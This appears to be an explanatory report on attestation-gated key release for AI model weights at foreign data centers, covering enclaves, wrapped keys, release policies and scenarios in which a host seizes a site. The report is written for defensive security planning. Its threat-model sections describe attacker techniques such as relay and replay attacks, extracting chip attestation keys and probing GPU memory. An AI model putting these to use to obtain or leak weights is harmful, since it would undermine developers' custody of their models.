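# Attestation-gated release and revocation of AI model weight keys when a foreign host seizes the data center

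## How encrypted weights, enclaves and key release work

Attestation-gated key release lets the owner of an AI model run it on machines the owner does not control. The owner sends those machines an encrypted copy of the model and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. A machine gets the key only after its hardware has produced an attestation, a signed statement of which chip, firmware and code are running. The method is part of confidential computing, which banks and hospitals use to process sensitive records on computers they do not own.

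AI companies need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone who holds them in readable form can run the model without the company that owns it (the developer) and can strip out its safety measures. Developers still have reasons to put weights in buildings they don't own, sometimes in another country. A site near customers shortens network delays. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the policy blogger elsiejang1 also points to US export policy, which since July 2025 has promoted selling chips, data centers and models to partner countries as one package.

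The host of a foreign data center is its operator, together with the state that can compel or replace the operator. A seizure happens when the host, its government or an occupying force takes control of the data center against the developer's will. The developer then cannot send a technician or shut off the power, but it can still decide whether to release a key.

### Why the weights must be decrypted to run

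Encryption scrambles a file so that only the key can restore it, and a model's weights must normally be decrypted before the model can run. To produce an answer, a step known as inference, a chip turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, so it needs each weight's actual value, such as 0.37. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

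Disk encryption therefore protects the weights from a thief who carries off a drive, but not from someone who controls the server while the model is running, because the weights are then unencrypted in the server's memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same gap in cloud computing generally, where operators encrypt data on disk and on the network but decrypt it for processing. On an ordinary server, the memory can be read by the operating system, by the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and by any administrator who controls either of them. At a hosted site, the host controls the software and employs or directs the administrators.

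### Enclaves on the CPU and the GPU

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment whose memory the host's software cannot read. The processor enforces this barrier because an administrator could switch off one made only of software. In data centers, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, built mainly with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. A host that copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext.

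The program inside the enclave is not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The developer has to keep all secrets out of the program, because the host has a copy of the file and could reverse-engineer anything hidden there. The enclave therefore starts without the decryption key and has to receive it from outside once it is running.

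A CPU enclave alone would leave the weights exposed, because AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for bulk multiplication such as NVIDIA's GPUs. The protected region must therefore include the accelerator and the wiring between it and the CPU. NVIDIA's GPUs cannot provide this protection on their own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper, lists a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV as a precondition.

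When the confidential virtual machine starts, its NVIDIA driver and the GPU's firmware establish a shared session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a common secret over a line that others can tap. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU, and places them in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both chips can reach and the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside its own protected memory, so a probe on the connection between the chips picks up only ciphertext. Some newer CPU and GPU pairs can encrypt that connection directly, without the buffer.

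Gu and colleagues, who studied NVIDIA's H100, report that the GPU protects its memory by access control and does not encrypt it. The hardware blocks direct outside reads and writes to a large part of the memory, 90% in their example. This protection depends on nobody opening the chip package and probing the wires between the processor and its memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, but they measured speed and took the security guarantee as given. A developer worried about seizure should assume that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory and protected only by access control.

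Speed matters because few customers would buy a protection that halved a server's output. Asad and Grunseid ran language models on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs, with the confidential mode on and off, and kept the disks and GPUs the same. With the mode on, well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%, and training lost 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this market, so an outside replication would be welcome, but nothing in the figures suggests that lost speed is the obstacle to adoption.

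### Which accelerators support enclaves

Large models often need several accelerators at once, so developers need to know whether one enclave can cover a group of chips and the links between them.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in extending enclaves across multiple GPUs. On its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, an enclave can cover a server's eight GPUs, but data passes between them unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. Blackwell encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. The current Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the full rack. In August 2026, NVIDIA described the rack as in full production.

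AMD announced enclaves on its GPUs later, with the MI400 series. The series has encrypted links between GPUs, and AMD says in a paper on its architecture that the MI455X, the model for large AI data centers, supports a trusted execution environment (AMD, 2026). Early in 2026, elsiejang1 had still found no enclave on AMD's GPUs themselves, only a way to attach the GPU to an enclave on the CPU. AMD describes the new feature in a sentence or two, and so far only the company's own statement supports the claim.

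Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents the TPU 8tx as a chip for secure and confidential inference and marks it "Coming soon". The page makes no such claim for Ironwood and Trillium, the TPUs that customers can rent today. elsiejang1 reports that a Google representative at an October 2025 workshop confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential inference.

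The evidence is weakest for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. The blogger elsiejang1 reviewed Amazon's public documentation in early 2026 and found no on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's, and also noted that Amazon's own enclaves have run only on the CPU. This is a single survey, and Amazon's offerings may have changed since.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for accelerators without their own enclave. The CPU's enclave treats the accelerator as an attached device, and the hardware blocks everything else from communicating with it. The weights then travel from CPU to accelerator unencrypted, and the two companies concede that the approach is not airtight. This weakness is serious at a site where the host may turn hostile, and it limits a developer's choice in late 2026 to NVIDIA's chips and perhaps AMD's newest.

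### Attestation

Over a network, an enclave looks like any other computer, so a host could pass off an ordinary machine as one. Attestation is meant to expose this substitution. Its standard terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The attester, here the enclave, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to release the key. The key service, which releases the weight key, can act as both verifier and relying party or leave verification to a separate service.

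Most of the evidence consists of measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. As the machine starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the program, and signs them. The verifier compares them with those of the version the developer approved. The CPU and the GPU each sign their own statement, and the verifier needs both.

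NVIDIA's GPUs also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Attestation adds protection because, as Gu and colleagues explain, signed firmware can still contain a known vulnerability, and NVIDIA may have revoked that firmware since signing it. The GPU's attestation includes measurements of the firmware and the current security settings, so a verifier can reject a machine that runs an outdated version.

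The verifier also has to check whose key signed the attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the chip derives a secret attestation key from it to sign attestations. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain owner. In a certificate chain, the manufacturer's root key signs the certificate for the chip's identity key, sometimes through intermediate keys, and the identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. The verifier holds a copy of the manufacturer's root certificate and checks each signature in the chain. If all of them are valid, the attestation was signed with a key that belongs to a real chip from that manufacturer. An attacker who extracts such a key can forge attestations that pass the same check, so a developer may restrict release to chips it recorded beforehand.

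A host could also try to replay an old attestation. It might record the signed statement of a sound machine on Monday and send it again on Friday on behalf of a machine it has tampered with. To prevent this, the verifier starts each exchange by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, and the hardware includes the nonce in what it signs. The verifier would reject Monday's statement on Friday because it contains the wrong nonce. The signed statement also includes a new public key from the enclave, while the matching private key stays inside the enclave. The key service encrypts its reply to that public key, so the host can relay the reply but cannot decrypt it.

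An attestation covers the chip, the firmware and the code, but not who controls the building. If the host seizes the data center without tampering with a machine, that machine will still produce a valid attestation, so the developer has to learn of the seizure some other way.

### Wrapped keys

The key service usually controls access to the weights through a wrapped key, without storing or handling the weights themselves. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, which make a file of about one terabyte. The developer encrypts the file with a random 32-byte key, A, then encrypts A with a second key, B, to produce the wrapped key. The wrapped key can be stored on the host's disks next to the encrypted weights, because both are useless without B, which stays inside the key service.

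To run the model, an enclave sends the service the wrapped key and its attestation. If the attestation passes, the service uses key B to recover key A, encrypts A to the enclave's fresh public key, and sends it back. The enclave can then decrypt the terabyte of weights locally, so only a few dozen bytes of key material cross the border.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that with a key service, reading the weights requires authorization from the service rather than knowledge of the key. The developer can withdraw that authorization. It can also go further and destroy every copy of B, which makes all the wrapped copies of A useless, including any that the host made in advance. Neither measure stops an enclave that has already received A from reading the weights.

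### The three states of the weights

In such a system, the weights at a hosted site can be in any of three states, and machines in the same building may hold them in different states.

| State | What is at the site | Effect if the developer withholds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted on disk | The encrypted weights and the wrapped key | The weights stay unreadable, however many copies the host makes |
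| Key in transit to an enclave | An enclave that has asked for key A and does not yet have it | The service sends no reply, and the model never starts |
| Decrypted in enclave memory | Key A and the plain weights inside a running enclave | None: the model goes on running |

Withholding a key affects the first two states but not the third, and every design for surviving a seizure has to account for that limit.

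The second state is brief, and the developer's control over it ends when the service sends its reply, which cannot be recalled. In the third state, the enclave can keep running the model without anything more from the developer. To prepare for this, a developer can write the approved program to request renewed permission at intervals and erase the weights if none arrives. The erasure then depends on that program running as written on a machine the host possesses.

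The third state also ends when the machine stops. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware destroys the temporary keys protecting the virtual machine and the GPU when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The weights at the site are then back in the first state, and the enclave has to request key A again unless the developer has allowed it to store a copy locally. A host that has seized a running model therefore has good reason to keep the power on.

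## Stating what a host can do in a seizure

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach and which attacks the system should withstand. A developer that buys confidential computing usually starts from the hardware maker's threat model, which suits a host that has a business to protect. After a seizure, the host no longer fits that description, so the developer has to write its own threat model.

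### What NVIDIA's design leaves out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the documentation for its reference design, sets out what each party in a deployment controls. The platform operator runs the physical machines, network and storage, but under the design it cannot access the unencrypted weights or the keys.

NVIDIA still trusts the operator to keep the machines running and reachable. The operator can power a machine off, block its network or refuse to start the enclave, and NVIDIA states that confidential computing does not prevent this. The company also treats as out of scope physical attacks, a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels, which leak information indirectly through signals such as the time or electricity a computation takes.

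These exclusions are reasonable for ordinary hosting. An operator that cuts off a paying customer loses revenue, and one caught probing a customer's servers would struggle to attract others. After a seizure, the captor (whoever now controls the site) has no such customers to lose and may answer to no court. It controls both the network and the hardware, so neither of NVIDIA's assumptions holds. The captor can cut the network to block the developer's instructions, and holding the hardware gives it time to attack the chips undisturbed.

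An ordinary customer worries about availability because the host could switch the machines off, but a developer worried about its weights would welcome a shutdown, which leaves only ciphertext behind. The weights are in danger when a machine stays powered on but loses its connection to its owner.

### Five cases

A host can seize a data center in several ways, and each leaves the host with different things. The table assumes a simple design in which the key service runs outside the host country and an enclave keeps the weight key until the enclave stops running.

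| Case | What the captor holds | What the developer still sees | How long the captor has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order served on the operator | Encrypted weights, running enclaves, staff who must obey | Normal service and valid attestations, unless someone warns it | Until the enclaves stop, and longer if the developer keeps releasing keys unaware |
| Links cut while machines run on | Encrypted weights, running enclaves | Silence from the whole site | As long as power and hardware last |
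| Armed occupation of a live hall | Encrypted weights, running enclaves, staff under duress and whatever passwords they have | News reports, and perhaps normal service | As long as power and hardware last |
| Machines powered off and carried away | Encrypted weights, wrapped keys, the chips, any key stored on the machines | Machines that go silent and do not return | No limit, but the weights stay unreadable without a key |
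| Quiet tampering before an open break | Copies of the encrypted weights, and whatever its probes collect | Normal service, perhaps with odd repairs or restarts | Months or years |

A recent Russian decree suggests how a legal order could work. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, Vladimir Putin ordered the owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state. A government commission can claim that capacity, and the owner must then make it accessible within 24 hours, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*. The decree concerns capacity, so a state that wanted a tenant's model would need a different order. The same method would still work, because the owner and staff would stay in place and keep the machines running while the state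 directed their use.

If ordered to hand over the weights, the operator could give only ciphertext. A government that understood the system would ask for physical access to the machines and forbid the operator to tell the developer. It could also order the developer's local subsidiary to hand over the key itself, if the subsidiary runs the key service or employs someone who can change its release rules. NVIDIA's exclusion of a compromised key-release administrator applies to this situation.

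A host needs only access to the network equipment to cut the links. Enclaves that already hold the key can keep answering users inside the country, but the developer loses contact with all of them. Outsiders can usually tell when the links were cut, but not why. During Sudan's civil war, two internet monitoring services recorded a sharp drop in Sudanese traffic at about 4:15 and 4:30 one afternoon in February 2024, according to Global Voices. Telecom sources blamed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, and said it had shut the networks down without permanent damage. An RSF source denied responsibility, according to The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say*.

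A host that cuts the seized data center's network links also loses access to the key service. Each crash or hardware failure then leaves it with fewer running models, unless the site holds a local copy of the key.

The best evidence on armed occupation of a working server room also comes from Sudan. RSF soldiers raided the main switching sites of three telecom companies in Khartoum and ordered the engineers at gunpoint to cut communications, according to a report on allAfrica. The soldiers brought their own technicians to check that the engineers complied. A developer therefore can't count on local staff to stall or quietly sabotage the machines, and should not ask them to take that risk.

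Messages from an occupied site are also poor evidence of its condition. When the RSF took the data center of Sudatel, one of the three companies, it published a video in which people who said they worked there praised the RSF's care for the site, according to Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question*. A developer could learn very little from a site manager's call to say that all is well. It is safer to give local staff no password or device that can release a key, which also gives a captor less reason to threaten them.

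An occupation can also last longer than a plan for a short outage covers. According to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, the RSF came to control all of the three companies' main data centers in Khartoum, and Sudatel's network, Sudani, returned only after a new data center opened in Port Sudan.

A captor that powers the machines off and removes them loses the decrypted weights but keeps the encrypted ones, which it can store for years in the hope that someone leaks the key or finds a flaw in the chips. The developer's main worry is then a sealed key, which is stored on a machine so that only that machine, running the same approved code, can recover it. Operators like sealed keys because they let a server restart during a network failure, but they also let a captor restart the server in another building without the developer's approval.

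Some captors may want only the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers with AI chips worth more than $12 million, or about $400,000 per server. The shippers had declared them as ordinary electronics. Officers had found 72 more in June. At those prices, a captor could sell stolen servers even if their disks were blank.

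The host has the most time if it tampers with the hardware secretly while relations are good. Its technicians then have ordinary reasons to enter the hall and replace parts. They could attach probes that read memory, or report a working GPU as broken and send it to a laboratory. If the laboratory extracts the chip's attestation key, the host can forge attestations and may obtain the weight key from the developer's service. The developer would still see valid attestations and a normal bill, so it might not notice the tampering.

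A host can also prepare this way before any of the other four cases. A host that has spent a year studying the hardware needs far less time once it cuts the links or sends in soldiers. A developer that assumes the host has no head start will probably underestimate how fast the host can work.

### Stargate UAE and the 2026 attacks

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Under an agreement announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus and operates it with several US companies. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts should start up in 2026. According to The National's *UAE's AI power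 advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), it was unclear how far the work had progressed by October, but El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described that first part as almost finished.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the builder, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A government order would therefore meet little resistance inside the company. The American partners are more likely to object or to warn a developer, so it matters which company's employees run each hall. The UAE has promised strict measures against diversion of the technology, and there is no public sign that it plans to seize anything.

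In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian drones directly struck two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that the fences, guards and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles.

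The strikes also showed how quickly local authorities can take control of a site's power. At one UAE site, the fire department shut off the main supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to AWS status messages in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By September, AWS still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain days after Iran warned that it could target American companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

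In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. In September, Reuters reported, citing six unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising the campus plan. Four expected a network of smaller sites across the country, and officials were also considering underground halls and air defenses. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former Revolutionary Guard commander, renewed the threat against AI facilities in the region if fighting resumed.

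All of these were attacks or threats of attack on facilities, not seizures. Iran struck from a distance, nobody is known to have taken control of the machines, and the host governments were victims too. The events still matter for a developer's planning because air defenses would bring the host's armed forces closer to the data halls, and a long war would make it harder to tell a seizure from an ordinary outage.

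A break could also start with the developer's own government. On November 20, 2026, despite the US policy of promoting AI exports, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Days later, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) covered new US export restrictions on using overseas data centers to get around chip controls. The UAE's access to advanced American chips without individual licenses lasts only until about April 2027. If Washington forced American companies to leave, a host that had paid for the buildings would have a motive to keep what was inside them.

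### The nearest precedent

No government or armed group is publicly known to have seized an AI data center. The Sudanese takeovers involved telecom equipment, and the Malaysian customs officers stopped servers in transit. The nearest precedent for a state keeping advanced foreign-owned machines against their owners' will is Russia's retention of leased aircraft in 2022.

Withholding new keys would hamper a seized site much as losing manufacturer support hampered Russian airlines after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to end their contracts with the airlines and take back their planes, but Russia restricted the planes' departure and let the airlines enter them in its own register. Although the leasing companies still had legal title, several hundred planes stayed, and many kept flying. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and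 support, which made the planes harder to maintain but did not ground the fleet.

Unlike a plane, a model can be copied any number of times once a captor reads its weights, and no payment would bring the copies back. A foreign airport can impound a seized plane that lands there, and some leasing companies recovered money from insurers or through settlements with the Russian side. But the leasing companies couldn't make a plane stop flying when a permission expired, whereas a developer can build such a limit into the approved program.

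## Setting up key release step by step

Before the first hosted machine starts, the developer chooses which program may hold the weights, which machines may run that program, and how the key reaches them. These choices set many of the developer's limits on what anyone who later seizes the data center can do. The two most complete published designs are one by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and one by NVIDIA. The first describes the exchange between enclave and key service in four steps. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has nine steps, from the first build of the software to the first customer request.

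### Building and measuring the image

The developer starts with the enclave image, the file that contains everything the confidential virtual machine will run. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the image holds the inference server, the startup and model-loading code, certificate handling and health checks. The developer leaves out software the program does not need and disables interactive logins, which engineers could use to fix faults, because a captor with an engineer's password could use them too.

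The build tools then compute the image's measurement, and the developer records it as the approved version. The measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. Imran Siddique, an executive at the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, points out in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that an approved program with a function that exports the weights still has that function after attestation. Someone therefore has to search the source code for every way that weights or keys could leave the enclave.

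That review is wasted if the finished image doesn't match the source code. An attacker who controls the build computer could add a few lines that leak the weights, and the developer would then approve the hash of the altered image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one remedy, a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and should get identical files. If the files differ, something went wrong on one of the computers. The host can also repeat the build to check that the image does not leak its customers' data.

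### Encrypting the weights

Next, the developer encrypts the weights with key A and wraps A with key B. Without this step, the host could copy the unencrypted weights from disk, and the rest of the procedure would not protect them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, a standard cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a one-terabyte file must be split into at least 15 messages. Each needs a different starting value, because two messages that share a key and a starting value reveal how their contents differ.

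The enclave must also check that it has loaded the right weights. Attestation covers the program present at startup, but the weights are usually loaded from disk afterwards. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, therefore verifies them separately. The open-source security group OpenSSF (2025) has published a format for this that lists the hash of every file in a model under a single signature. Without such a check, the host could give the loader its own file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a bug in the code that reads the file could then let an attacker run commands inside the enclave.

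### Separate keys for each site

Suppose the developer runs the same model at ten sites and uses one wrapping key, B, for all of them. If a host seizes one site, the developer can refuse that site's requests, but it cannot destroy B without stopping new key releases at the other nine. With a separate wrapping key for each site, it can destroy the seized site's key at once and leave the others working. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, since a thief who obtains that key may decrypt all of them.

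Separate wrapping keys don't fully protect the weights if all ten sites hold the same encrypted file. Key A decrypts every copy, and the developer has to keep using A at the nine remaining sites. The captor can store its copy for years and wait for A to leak from any of those sites, a strategy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later".

To close the gap, the developer can re-encrypt the weights for each site under a different A. Encrypting a terabyte at two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes. If the host seizes a site, the developer destroys its own copies of that site's A and B. A key that leaks elsewhere then cannot decrypt the seized weights, although an enclave at the seized site that already holds A can keep using it.

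Separate keys do not protect the other sites if the captor reads the weights themselves, because all ten sites run the same model. As elsiejang1 writes, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data center in the deployment. A developer can limit that risk only by choosing which models to send to which sites.

### Writing the release policy

The release policy lists the conditions that an enclave must meet before it receives the key. A simple policy for one site could look like this:

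| Field | Sample value | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Image hash | Hash of build 41 only | Altered programs and retired builds |
| Firmware floor | CPU and GPU firmware from September 2026 or later | Chips with known flaws that an update fixes |
| Debug | Off | Enclaves that the host can inspect |
| GPU mode | Confidential mode on for all eight GPUs, with encrypted links | GPUs whose memory the host can read |
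| Chip list | CPUs and GPUs that the developer recorded at delivery | Genuine chips from anywhere else |
| Site | Site 7, with its own A and B | Wrapped keys from other sites |
| Expiry | A set number of hours after release | Enclaves that keep the key indefinitely |

When the developer retires a build, it removes the build's image hash from the approved list. Otherwise, a host could keep an old image with a known bug, start it again, pass attestation and use the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

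The firmware floor is a minimum version, so the host can install newer firmware without waiting for a new policy. When a chip maker fixes a serious flaw, the developer raises the floor, and machines without the fix get no key the next time they request one. Because the host installs the firmware, the developer should warn the host before raising the floor. Otherwise, the developer risks shutting down its own service.

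Debug mode lets programmers look inside an enclave while they test it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too. The attestation shows whether debug mode is on. The GPU needs its own check because the host's staff turn on its confidential mode.

The chip list restricts release to enrolled chips, which limits what an attacker can do with an attestation key extracted from an unenrolled chip. The expiry sets when the approved program must renew its permission or erase the key and weights.

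The site field does not prove where a server is, because an attestation does not include location. The key service can only infer the site from the chips and the wrapped key that the enclave presents, and both would still match if a captor moved the whole server to another city. The server's network address is not proof either, since the host can route traffic through the original building.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key release policy can give themselves the ability to decrypt the weights. A developer should therefore require at least two people to approve each change, and none of them should live or work where the host state can detain them.

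### Starting the machine and collecting evidence

In NVIDIA's flow, the host's staff configure the firmware and operating system, assign GPUs to the virtual machine, set the GPU mode and start the developer's image. They could do any of this badly or dishonestly, so the developer relies on attestation evidence rather than the host's word to detect problems with the setup.

Once the enclave is running, it creates a new key pair and requests the weight key. The verifier replies with a nonce, which prevents the host from replaying an old attestation. The enclave then returns its public key and evidence about the CPU, the GPUs and the image, all bound to that nonce. If the verifier checked only the CPU, it could release the weight key to a sound enclave attached to an unprotected GPU.

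### Why every GPU needs attestation

A model with a trillion one-byte weights does not fit on one GPU. If the software divides it evenly among eight, each holds about 125 gigabytes. If the verifier checks only seven GPUs and the host has tampered with the other one, the host can read an eighth of the weights. It could then restart the server with the tampered GPU in another position and read a different eighth, so eight runs could in principle yield the whole model.

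The verifier needs an attestation report from each GPU, and the policy must state how many GPUs to expect. Otherwise, the host could leave out a tampered one. The approved program should also collect each report itself, over its encrypted session with that GPU. If it accepted reports from the host's software, the host could connect a tampered GPU and supply a report from a sound one.

IETF's *CoRIM* (2025), a draft format for describing machines to a verifier, calls a device with several attesting parts a composite attester. It can describe the parts and how they fit together, so the verifier can compare the whole server against that description.

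The links between GPUs also matter, because weights and intermediate results may travel over them. A policy for NVIDIA's Hopper servers cannot require encrypted links, and cloud companies are still introducing the feature on newer systems. In October 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave said it intended to extend confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of NVIDIA's HGX Rubin NVL8, starting with selected machines. It expected to offer that system in the fourth quarter of that year.

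When a model needs several servers, each server's enclave has to make its own request to the key service, and the enclaves should check one another's attestations before exchanging data. An unchecked server would expose its share of the weights, just as an unchecked GPU would.

### Comparing the evidence with reference values

Besides checking signatures, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes and settings of an approved machine. Without this comparison, the key service would release the key to any program that the host ran in a genuine enclave.

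The developer supplies the reference values for its own image, and the chip makers supply them for their firmware. IETF's draft *CoRIM* (2026) also covers endorsements, which are statements about a device that the device cannot generate itself, such as security certification results. With a common format, developers would not have to write a separate checker for each chip maker's files.

NVIDIA's verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or image measurements, disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings. It also rejects revoked collateral, such as a certificate that the chip maker has withdrawn, but it needs current revocation lists to do this.

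If a list is missing or a value does not match, the service should fail closed, as NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires. Otherwise, a host that could block the revocation list might get a key for a chip with revoked firmware. But a fault at a chip maker's server can then stop healthy machines from restarting. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping recent copies of the lists, if it decides in advance how old they may be.

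The verifier can belong to another company. Cohere, which develops language models, uses Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, for its encrypted product, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Using an outside verifier saves the developer from building one, but an error in that verifier could release the key to the wrong machine. The key service should at least check the verifier's signature and confirm that the result is for the current request.

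NVIDIA also requires a record of attestations and key releases that contains no prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data. After a seizure, the developer could use that record to see which machines had received the key and when.

### Sending the key to the right enclave

A fresh, genuine attestation can come from a different machine than the one requesting the key. Suppose the host has one uncompromised machine running the approved enclave and a second machine running its own software. The second machine requests the key and receives a nonce. It passes the nonce to the first machine, gets back a valid attestation, and forwards it to the key service. If the service then sends the key over its open connection to the second machine, the host's software receives the key. This is a relay attack, and a nonce does not stop it because the attestation is fresh.

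The developer can stop the attack by tying the evidence to the channel that carries the key, a technique called channel binding. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP attestations each include a 64-byte field for the enclave to fill. The enclave hashes the nonce together with its fresh public key and puts the result in that field. The hardware signs the field along with the measurements. The key service then hashes the nonce it sent together with the public key it received. If the two hashes match, it encrypts A to that public key.

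The host's machine then cannot read the reply. Nor can it substitute its own public key, since the hashes would no longer match.

The enclave must also check the key service's identity. All the enclave's traffic passes through the host, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an enclave that fails to validate certificates could connect to an impostor. A false key service could later approve renewals that the real one had refused. The developer can put the real service's public certificate in the image. The certificate is not a secret, and replacing it would change the image's measurement.

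The enclave then decrypts A, uses it to decrypt the weights and loads them onto the GPUs. The program must keep A out of any storage or management tool that the host can read. If it wrote A to a log or an error report, the host could read the key without attacking the hardware. Once the weights are loaded, the inference server starts accepting requests.

### How the two designs differ

The designs largely agree on the order of events, but each is more exact where the other is brief.

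| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Principles and risks for hardware from any maker | A deployment design for NVIDIA's GPUs |
| Replay | The four release steps do not include a nonce | The verifier must send a fresh nonce |
| Relay | The attestation contains the enclave's public key | The nine steps call for a secure channel but do not explain the binding |
| GPUs | Treats the accelerator as one device and leaves links between accelerators out of scope | Requires GPU evidence and an approved GPU state |
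| Image | Reproducible builds, analysis of the finished program, or a ready-made image that others have checked | Signed and measured images, with further review for sensitive uses |
| Key service | Compares three locations | Uses an on-premises service |

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the further review can include source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build. A developer that fears a seizure may never get another chance to inspect the machines, so it should require a reproducible build.

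Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume that the attacker has complete control of everything outside the enclave, including the network and storage. This suits a seizure better than NVIDIA's assumption that the operator can be trusted to keep the service available. A sound procedure would take the nonce and GPU checks from NVIDIA and the key exchange from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Neither design includes a settled method for attesting every GPU in a large group, so the developer has to add one.

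NVIDIA's choice of an on-premises key service needs the most caution, since a captor could seize the service together with the machines it controls.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed standard for key release. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes it as a way to protect a model from the customer who runs it. OPAQUE's release consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests.

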